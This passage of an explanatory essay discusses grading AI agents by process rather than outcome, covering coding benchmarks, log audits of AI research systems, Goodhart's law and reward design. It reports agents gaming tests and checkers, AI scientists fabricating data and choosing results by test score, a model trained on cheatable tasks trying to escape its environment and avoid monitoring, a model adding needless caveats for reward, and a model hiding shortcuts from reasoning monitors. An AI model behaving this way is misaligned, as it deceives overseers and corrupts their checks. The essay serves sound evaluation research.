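The gap between the best and worst of these six models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. A company choosing among them would learn more from the new version. But the tasks and the criteria both changed, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the finer grading.

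In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The share of its patches that maintainers would merge could differ, because a model could score 49% either by getting full marks on 49 of 100 tasks and failing a blocking criterion on the rest, or by passing every blocking criterion but earning only about half of the points. If all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of Fable's patches must have passed the blocking criteria, and the share is probably higher.

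Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. Still, FrontierCode comes much closer than SWE-bench Verified to measuring what a software company wants to know about a patch, although it remains a final-quality grade.

### Patches copied from the project's history

Some of METR's agents found the human programmer's fix on GitHub, which hosts the projects' code. METR left these runs out of its analysis. A more detailed rubric would not have helped, because the maintainers had already merged the fix that the agent copied. The copy would be useful to someone who needed that problem fixed, but it is not evidence that the agent could fix a new one.

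Kirgis and colleagues report the same behaviour on SWE-bench, where agents could look up later versions of the code in the project's own history. They collected such cases by reading hundreds of logs and published evaluations. Pass/fail scores also hid faults in the tests that made agents look worse than they were. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% by installing software packages that the test should have provided. Harmless and disastrous failures also get the same score, so an agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code.

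Their most detailed example is τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which they ran with 13 models. On average, an agent got 20.8% of the tasks right in all five of its runs. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that the better agents failed more often than the weaker ones, because a fault in the task was a likely explanation. Two AI judges read the full logs along with the airline's policy and the expected answer, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

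Half of the tasks turned out to be faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the other 25 tasks, the average was 40.0%. The two averages imply that, on average, agents solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts, so those tasks revealed very little about the agents' ability.

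In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same success rate, but according to the logs, the GPT-4 Turbo agent was roughly four times as likely to give in. Their success rates may have been similar because an agent gets zero for a task whether it gives in once in five conversations or every time.

Reading logs is also inexact. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but only 23 and 24 of these, respectively, were among the 25 that the researchers had identified. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the researchers' 25, so the two teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks.

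### Fragile successes

Kirgis and colleagues used logs mainly to find out what a benchmark score was worth. He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, use them to grade the agent's way of working. They look for 11 kinds of defect in four groups:

| Group | Defects |
|---|---|
| Context (the text the model has in front of it) | Keeping outdated material; overlong standing instructions; repeatedly loading information and then discarding it |
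| Use of tools | Repeating a step when nothing has changed; going round in a loop; taking a step and never using the result; a run that keeps growing without progress |
| Organisation of the work | A component that only passes work along; components so entangled that an error in one is hard to isolate |
| The tools themselves | Similar tools with inconsistent formats; a useful tool that the agent rarely finds |

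Software converts each log to a standard format, looks for evidence of each defect, and estimates how likely the defect is to be real. It also scores how easily a person could understand the run, interrupt it, correct it, undo it or take over. Two people independently labelled the defects in 200 cases to calibrate and check the software. The software was right in 86% of its flags for repeated steps, but only 55% of its flags for rarely found tools.

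A "fragile success" is a run in which the agent gets the right result by a poor process. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, the rate of fragile successes ranged from 10.8% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 20.2% for OpenCode with Qwen3 Coder Plus. Their outcome scores were much closer, at 0.768 and 0.712. The rate also varied with the agent software, from 11.7% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI to 14.6% for the same model in OpenCode.

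These results add little for someone who only wants to pick the best agent. Ranking the 11 combinations by process instead of outcome only swaps two neighbours, whose outcome scores are 0.745 and 0.744. He and colleagues accept this and present the benchmark as a way to diagnose agents, not as a replacement for outcome scores. For example, it can show a developer that an agent keeps repeating steps, which is a specific problem to fix.

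The word "fragile" also suggests that these successes would break easily. Overlong runs and unused steps were more common in runs that failed, but hard tasks probably cause both long runs and failures. To test whether the successes are fragile, someone would have to rerun the agent on slightly altered tasks. Most of the 11 defects concern waste and confusion, and none of them is a coding error.

### Ranking 155,144 successful runs

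Developers often train a coding agent on records of another agent's successful runs, usually selected by whether the final patch passed the tests. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) scored 155,144 such runs without using an AI judge or looking at the patch. The score combines seven simple measures. Some track whether the agent narrows its search to the relevant files, another whether it does what it just said it would do, and another whether it tries something different after an error.

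Two of the runs solved the same problem in pygments, a program that colours code to make it easier to read, and both patches passed the tests. One run took 36 steps, in which the agent read the code, diagnosed the fault, planned a fix and reviewed it. The other took 73 steps, many of which interrupted or killed stalled commands. On the measure of trying something different after an error, the first run scored 1 and the second scored 0.

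People mostly agreed with the score. Li and colleagues showed software-engineering students 900 pairs of successful runs on the same task, without the scores, and had Claude Sonnet-5 judge the same pairs. They set aside 176 pairs whose verdicts changed with the order of presentation. On the rest, the students agreed with the score 78.7% of the time, and the model agreed with it 75.4% of the time. The discarded pairs were presumably the hardest to judge, so agreement on all 900 would be lower.

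Li and colleagues also trained the same model on different sets of 1,024 runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 24.4% of the problems with no extra training, 24.8% after training on random successful runs, 27.6% after training on the best-scored runs, and 21.8% after training on the worst-scored. Training on the worst-scored runs, though they were successful, may have made the model worse. Each version was trained only once, and the difference of 14 problems out of 500 between the best-scored and random runs could be due to chance. The 29-problem difference between the best-scored and worst-scored runs is more convincing.

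### Does an error count if the agent repairs it?

Programmers write tests to find mistakes, so an agent that runs a test, sees it fail and corrects its code is doing what a good programmer does. It seems unfair to penalise it for the mistake. Counting every failed test as a fault would also favour agents that never test anything, just as first-pass yield favours a team that never reviews its drafts.

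Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) build this view into *RigorBench*, a benchmark for coding agents that treats verification and recovery from errors as parts of a disciplined process, along with planning and knowing when to abstain. Similarly, He and colleagues do not count rerunning a test as a defect if the agent has changed the code in between. This differs from a factory retesting a faulty unit until it passes, because nobody has repaired the unit.

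The objection is right about many errors, but not all. Whether it holds for a given error depends on how much work the repair took, whether the agent would have noticed the error without that particular test, and whether the repair removed the cause.

Suppose a company asks an agent to write code that sets the next due date for a monthly bill. The agent's first version adds one to the month. For a bill dated 31 January, it produces 31 February, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes. The company's existing test for this date fails, and the agent changes the code until the test passes.

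The cost is the easiest of the three to check. One extra step for a repair shouldn't matter, but if the repair doubles the length of the run, as from 36 steps to 73, the company waits longer and spends more on computing. The company can see the added cost on its bill without reading any logs, and Cognition publishes the average cost of a run alongside its scores. Even an expensive repair by the agent may cost less than the 26 minutes of a programmer's time that METR's reviewers estimated for patches that had passed the tests. The logs are useful if the company wants to know why one agent costs more than another.

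It matters more whether the agent would have noticed the error by itself, because the next project may not have a test that catches it. Say an agent makes an error in 30% of its patches and depends entirely on tests to notice them, as Team A depended on its reviewer. It will deliver a faulty patch 1.5% of the time in a project whose tests catch 95% of errors, and 15% of the time in one whose tests catch half.

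Logs show whether the agent found an error by rereading its own code, by writing a new test, or only when an existing test failed. Nguyen's cosmology agent usually relied on comparisons with an older program, which most projects don't have. A more direct method is to remove some tests before the agent starts and count how many of the errors it still finds. In METR's table, all four patches that passed the maintainers' tests had too few tests of their own, which is a reason to expect agents to miss errors when tests are removed. The next person or agent to change that code would also have had less warning of a mistake. Newer models may well write better tests, and FrontierCode includes test quality in its criteria.

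The agent could also make the failing test pass without fixing the cause. It might add a line that returns 28 February whenever the date is 31 January. The test would pass, but the program would still crash on 31 March, and in a leap year the January bill would be due a day early. Nguyen's agent made the same mistake when it tuned a constant until every test passed. A proper repair would use the last day of the next month whenever that month is too short.

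This kind of bad repair remains in the patch, so the company can find it without the logs. A reviewer reading the code will probably notice the special case, and a few more test dates would expose it automatically. A process score could easily miss it, because an agent could add the special case in a short, tidy run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not check whether a passing patch addresses the underlying cause.

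Benchmarks with hidden tests are weak evidence about how often coding agents write special cases to pass tests. METR notes that its agent could hardly have done this for tests it had never seen, but at work an agent can usually read every test its code has to pass.

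## Papers written by automated research systems

A maintainer reviewing a patch can at least run the code, but a reviewer of a scientific paper usually sees only the manuscript, sometimes with code attached, and has to trust its description of the experiments. This is a bigger problem when an AI system has done the research without a physicist like Nguyen or Schwartz following the work.

An automated research system takes a description of a research task and returns a finished paper. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and drafts the manuscript. It usually tries many versions of an experiment and scores them to decide which to develop and report. The manuscript is the deliverable, and the logs and code record how the system produced it.

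In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) note that several papers written by automated research systems, with varying amounts of human help, had passed peer review at AI conferences or their workshops. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that a reviewer might miss: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data during development, reporting whichever metric looks best, and choosing results by their test scores.

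### An invented research task

Language models are trained on so much of the internet that a system might do well on a published task just by having memorized it, so Luo and colleagues invented a new one. Each example is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject the row. The rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a machine-learning method that works out the rule from examples.

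Researchers usually divide such examples into three sets. They fit a method to the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the method will work on new examples.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues told them to pick four datasets from a list of 20. The datasets covered five levels of difficulty and had meaningless names, and the list was in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it knew the best previous score on each one, which revealed the difficulty. It made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest level when it knew the scores, compared with 18.0% when it didn't.

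To test for leaked data, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20 or 30% of the labels in the test set, so that even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100% in four of its 20 runs, but inspection of the code showed that it had instead replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up. The papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also made up its own data in one run and left this out of the paper. This could not be detected from the score, which was 66%, below the expected maximum of 70%.

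For the third fault, the systems could report two equally valid metrics, one weighted towards rows with many shapes and the other towards rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues added errors that lowered one metric more than the other. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the higher one. When the shape metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs, using others instead.

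### Choosing a result by its test score

Suppose a system tries 20 methods that would each get 70% of new examples right. On a test set of 1,000 examples, luck will spread their scores by a point or two in each direction. If the scores vary independently, the best will be about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only this method will overstate its accuracy by about 2.7 points, even though the score came from a real experiment. Readers could see the problem from the other 19 scores, but the paper leaves them out.

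To check whether the systems choose results this way, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects for each system. From each project's log they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They gave these to the part of the system that decides which experiment to pursue or report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked the system to choose again. They repeated each choice ten times, for 200 choices per condition.

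| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

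The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, but in the same direction. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates both times.

The AI Scientist v2 chose the third of the five candidates less often after the ranking was reversed. Reversing a ranking of five leaves the middle one in place, so this candidate's validation and test scores still agreed. A careful researcher who distrusted methods that did well on the validation set and badly on the test set would have moved toward it, so such caution does not explain the system's choices.

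The experiment doesn't measure how much this habit inflated the results in the finished papers. The inflation might be small here, because the test set had 10,000 examples, and with that many, the best of 20 equally good methods would gain less than one point by luck. The gain would be larger with a small test set.

### Auditing the paper and auditing the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

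| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | With logs and code: faulty projects flagged | With logs and code: sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

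The auditor judged 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code. Half the projects were faulty, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a one-point difference over 800 judgments could easily be due to luck.

Luo and colleagues also report an F1 score. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged projects that really are faulty:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

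From the papers alone, the auditor flagged 188 of the 400 faulty projects and about 177 of the 400 sound ones. Its precision was about 52%, its recall 47% and its F1 0.49. The published F1 is 0.48 because it averages the four faults' separate scores. With logs and code, F1 was 0.75. A coin toss would score about 0.50 and flagging every project would score 0.67, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. The gap between the two flag rates is a better measure, and it grew from 3 percentage points with the papers alone to 48 with logs and code.

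The study's design may explain part of this result. Leaked data and misused metrics were too rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For leaked data, they changed the code and then the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, no auditor could have found the fault by reading it, just as Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not detect a skipped eligibility check. But the auditor was also right only 57.5% of the time about easy benchmarks and 53.5% of the time about selection by test score, and these faults apparently needed less planting.

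Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed 22% of the faulty projects, and a third of those whose fault was selection by test score. If one paper in ten had a fault, a conference that audited 1,000 papers at these rates would flag about 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones. About 3% of the papers that passed would be faulty. Such an audit could help reviewers decide which papers to examine more closely, but a flag would be a bad reason to reject a paper.

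Auditors can miss a fault because the evidence is scattered. In a test described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a report had inflated a dataset's coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six AI auditors with the full record noticed, because the true number was in a separate file that the dataset's summary only pointed to. False alarms are also hard to count. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reviews 20 flags that an auditor raised on scientific code that passed its tests. Some concerned real differences between the code and its instructions, so the tests may have been too weak.

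### Skipped steps and invented tool use

Logs can also show that an agent never did the work it described. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, using agents that answer research questions. They wrote a checklist of required steps for each of 20 questions and had a language model compare the checklists with the agents' full records.

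One question was how many points drivers over 28 scored in total in a particular Formula One race. The agent built on GPT-4.1 answered correctly but added up the points itself, although the checklist required it to run code. This was a mild latent failure, and the agent scored 84 out of 100 for following the procedure. The agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. The one built on o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, picked the wrong race, and pretended to run code to add up the points.

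On 15 questions from an existing benchmark, o3-mini answered six correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered five, but the average procedure score was 44 for o3-mini and 70 for GPT-4.1-mini. Judged only by their answers, the two models would have seemed about equally good. Because the study used so few questions and tested models from 2025, it is mainly evidence that a model's procedure can be checked.

### Stronger systems in 2026

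*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. It ran six combinations of model and agent software on 50 research tasks. Two AI agents then searched the records of the 300 runs for 14 kinds of research integrity violation, from invented citations to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. They found 3,964 violations, and 299 of the 300 runs had at least one.

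Misreporting the work or exaggerating its contribution accounted for 57.6% of the violations. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Siow and colleagues also found many agents exploiting the tests. On a set of machine-learning tasks, they left the test files where the agent could open them but told it not to use them to develop its method. In 88% of these runs, the agent exploited the test cases or gamed the scoring program.

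The detector seems fairly reliable. On 60 other expert-labelled runs, 87% of its findings matched a violation the experts had marked, and it found 83% of the violations they marked. With an average of 13 findings per run, probably few of the 299 runs were free of violations. But the 99.7% figure counts a run with one exaggerated claim the same as a run full of invented citations, so it is weak evidence of how many of the papers were worthless.

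Siow and colleagues did not test how many violations a reader could find from the papers alone, so their work does not replicate the audit by Luo and colleagues. Some violations, such as an invented citation, are residual errors that a reviewer could find by looking up the reference, but others, such as a method tuned on the test data, may leave no trace in the manuscript.

Siow and colleagues also had an AI monitor watch 60 runs and tell the agent about violations as they happened. The number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 per run. GLM-5.3 was both the monitor and part of the detector that counted the remaining violations, so the true improvement may be smaller.

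### Do journals and conferences ask for logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of AI-generated research. Few seem to have done so. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, ask authors at the American Journal of Political Science to state which AI tools they used, for which tasks, and how people checked the output. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, explain that the Journal of Clinical Investigation also requires authors to state the tools and tasks. Neither policy mentions logs. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) lists five large AI conferences, including ICML and AAAI, as having no disclosure policy this year.

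*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference for AI-written papers that required a checklist of how much of each research stage AI had done. CAISc 2026, another such conference, also asks in its *Call For Papers* where humans intervened and requests "related AI use artifacts", which may or may not include logs.

A reviewer can't learn from a checklist which experiments the authors left out. At Agents4Science, an AI reviewer called one paper "technically flawless". A human reviewer noticed that the analysis of three datasets was incomplete and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the good results. A log of the experiments would probably have shown whether either was true.

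*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes, as a compromise, a short record of the choices that AI influenced, kept during the work. Such a record would be easier to read than a full log, but reviewers would have to trust whoever wrote it. Many developers would have to change their habits before reviewers could expect full logs. Of 24 automated research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% released their code, but only 38% released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

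### Unreported analyses by human researchers

Human researchers also leave out analyses that didn't work, and their readers can't see what was discarded either. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites earlier research on this "file drawer" of negative results. It would therefore be unfair to treat selective reporting as a fault unique to AI.

But an automated system can try far more versions. In the example of equally good methods, picking the best of 20 overstated accuracy by 2.7 points, and picking the best of 200 would overstate it by about 4. Software can also record every attempt automatically, whereas a person may forget an analysis abandoned months ago. Requiring logs is therefore more practical for AI research than for human research, if the logs cover everything the researchers tried. Someone could run the whole system ten times and submit the best paper, and that run's log would not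 include the other nine.

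## What happens when a grade is used to select, staff and train

Someone who runs a research system ten times and submits the best paper is using a score to choose. Companies also use scores to pick an AI model, decide how many reviewers to employ, or select successful runs to train a model on. A grade that leaves out corrections and skipped checks is only incomplete until somebody acts on it. After that, the things it leaves out can get worse while the grade stays the same or improves.

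Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which acting on a measure can spoil it:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly due to luck or other irrelevant factors, so choosing them selects for those factors too. | A coach picks basketball players by height alone. |
| Extremal | A relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for. |
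| Causal | The decision-maker's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. | A company builds so many windmills that they alter the wind it had measured. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure. | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). The cobra story, set in colonial India, may not be true. The variants often occur together, but choosing a model mainly involves the regressional variant, removing a reviewer mainly involves the causal variant, and giving a reviewer far more work mainly involves the extremal variant. The adversarial variant is probably the most serious when a developer trains a model on a grade or an employer bases pay on it.

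### Choosing a model

Suppose a company compares two AI models for writing reports. The fast model makes an error in 30% of its drafts and the careful one in 4%. A strict reviewer catches 99% of the errors from either model, so 0.3% and 0.04% of the delivered reports are faulty. The difference between the models shrinks from 26 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. If the company grades 200 delivered reports from each, one faulty report changes a model's score by half a point, which is more than the real difference. The chance that neither sample contains a faulty report is about even.

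If the grades are equal, the company will probably choose by price. Suppose the fast model costs $1 per report and the careful one costs $3. Each correction takes the reviewer 20 minutes, which costs $20 at $60 an hour. Including corrections, the average report costs $7 with the fast model ($1 + 0.30 × $20) and $3.80 with the careful one ($3 + 0.04 × $20). The company has chosen the model that costs nearly twice as much. Its accounts may never show this, because the wages for corrections look like any other wages, a complaint Feigenbaum made about factories. Counting each model's corrections would have been enough to avoid the mistake.

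If the grades differ, the company may choose the model that was luckier. In the simplest case of Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a score is the true quality plus random noise. If noise and true quality vary equally, a model that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better than average. A strict reviewer makes this problem worse. In the example, the reviewer cuts the real difference between the models to a hundredth of its size, but the random variation in the fast model's score only to about an eighth.

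*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as apparently the easiest to overcome, because a statistician can discount high scores for luck. Discounting won't help much here, though, since the reviewer's corrections have removed nearly all the information about which model is better, so the company needs to grade the drafts.

### Removing the reviewer

After a year with the fast model, a manager notices that only 0.3% of the reports were faulty and proposes removing the reviewer to save the salary. But the 0.3% measured the model and the reviewer together, as the client's grade did for the two report-writing teams. Without the reviewer, about 30% of the reports would be faulty. This is causal Goodhart, because the manager would remove one of the causes of the good grade.

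To justify the decision, the manager needs a grade for drafts that nobody has corrected. If a careful check of 300 randomly chosen drafts finds no errors, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of drafts contain an error. The same check on the fast model's drafts would find about 90 with errors. A careless check might also find no errors, so the manager should first test the checkers with planted errors.

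A company may instead keep the reviewer and send them more work. In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, 10% of drafts contain one, and the reviewer has 40 hours a week for checking. With 100 drafts a week, each gets 24 minutes, and the reviewer misses about one error every 12 weeks. With 400 drafts, each gets six minutes, and the reviewer misses about 12 errors a week. Even if a better AI model cut the draft error rate to 2.5%, the reviewer would miss about three errors a week. A catch rate measured at the old workload doesn't predict the rate at the new one, so this is an example of extremal Goodhart.

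Some recent accounts suggest that reviewers do get overloaded. Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, report on a discussion with people from industry at a New Zealand university. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang estimate that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". A senior manager at a multinational also told them of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

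Anthropic had a similar problem with the tasks it uses to train its models, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). In spring 2026, the company was creating these tasks faster than it could check them. Alerts that needed human attention piled up, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt much of its review system. It found that more than 10% of the tasks were faulty.

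Both accounts are evidence that the amount of work can outgrow the capacity to review it, but neither compares catch rates before and after the increase. The Anthropic reviewers might have dismissed some real alerts even with plenty of time.

Trust in AI may also lower the catch rate. Tate and Yang warn that companies may replace overworked experts with junior colleagues, who more readily trust AI-generated text and approve it quickly. This fits the mammogram experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists accepted more wrong suggestions than very experienced ones did. But Tate and Yang are describing what people told them. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months and plant errors at intervals.

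### Rewarding right answers

Training uses grades to make choices thousands of times over. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called a reward. Software then adjusts the model to make the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides rewards for reasoning into three broad categories, including these two:

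outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = score for step 1 + score for step 2 + … + score for the last step

An outcome reward is a final-quality grade. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't identify the step that caused a success or failure. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64, crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right, so training makes crossing out digits more likely. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong, so training on enough fractions would discourage it. But an outcome reward doesn't discourage a bad method that works on every training task, such as not checking customers' claims when every customer in training tells the truth. It also gives the same reward to a model that makes and corrects five errors as to one that makes none.

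Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the effect on primary-school maths problems. They trained one version of a language model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Some versions also learned from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how good a solution is. People checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version.

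| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with an error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on labelled steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got the right answer about equally often, but when they did, the one trained only on final answers made reasoning errors almost twice as often as the other. The exact rates are uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The rates for these two versions fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only errors that both checkers marked.

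The lowest rate was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier model. Surprisingly, this version's reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with those labels. Labels for every step may therefore not always be necessary, though Uesato and colleagues say this could be peculiar to their set of problems.

On harder maths, step labels helped more. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by an AI model. They used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 for every step would score 0.82, but if one step were at 0.3, the score would fall to 0.25. Given many solutions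 to each test problem, the reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from new science and maths exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

These percentages measure how well the reward models chose between existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the step labels to train the model that wrote the solutions. The two reward models were also trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical sets. Part of their advantage came from solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which count as good when only the answer is checked.

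Much newer models still produce such solutions. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option in a question about magnets after misreading the picture. Two south poles faced each other, so the magnets repelled, but the model wrote that a north pole faced a south pole and the magnets attracted. An outcome reward would have given it full marks. One example doesn't show how common this is. In the longer physics projects that You and colleagues tested, though, an AI reviewer rejected about 40% of the runs with correct numbers, some of them for faults in the written paper.

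A model can also get the reward without solving the problem. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked together on 71 maths problems. The researchers had told them not to cheat. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a fault in the program that checked the proofs, and news of it spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker accepted false solutions to the remaining problems. According to the logs, 9% of the agents exploited the fault deliberately and another 5% did so after hesitating, while 24% refused, and some of those reported the others through a complaints channel. The number of accepted proofs would have been a very misleading grade, and a developer who used it as a reward would have trained the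 model to exploit the fault.

Xataka reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had previously allowed cheating, to test the effects of such training. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted environment, change its own reward and avoid monitoring. Anthropic's released models did none of this in the same tests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model trained on these tasks still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but it would comply if the researchers mentioned that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A safety test that looked like ordinary use could therefore have missed this behavior.

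### Rewarding good steps

Rewarding the steps as well as the answer is an imperfect remedy, because a model can learn to collect points for steps, just as it can learn to exploit a faulty proof checker. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its own grader, for a problem whose answer is 117, gives 1 point for that answer, 0.6 for 118 (the result of one particular slip) and a step-based score for anything else. It deducts 0.3 if a model keeps repeating steps without reaching the answer. This reduces the reward for repetition, but a model that reaches 117 by bad reasoning still gets the full point.

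*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem with a model that earned points for the format of its answers while getting the answers wrong. The solution was to multiply the two scores instead of adding them, so that a neat wrong answer earns nothing. A developer could treat steps in the same way:

reward = correctness of the answer × quality of the steps

A right answer with steps scored at 0.5 would then get a reward of 0.5, and a wrong answer would get none, however good its steps looked. This seems better than either reward alone, provided the grader can recognise good steps. But the best judge that Fan and colleagues tested on agents' records correctly located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only about two-thirds of runs. Recognising good steps may also be harder outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes it as an open question whether models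 trained on labelled maths steps can find errors in fields such as medicine and law.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in February 2026 while training its model Mythos Preview. According to Xataka, one reward encouraged honesty, and the model learned to add excessive warnings and qualifications because they raised its score. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training task. Caveats are probably a reasonable sign of honesty when a model isn't rewarded for them.

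### When the reasoning affects the reward

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning during a training run at Google. The model then mentioned shortcuts much less often but did not take fewer.

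Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

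This was a small run, and its result did not go into any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single comparison.

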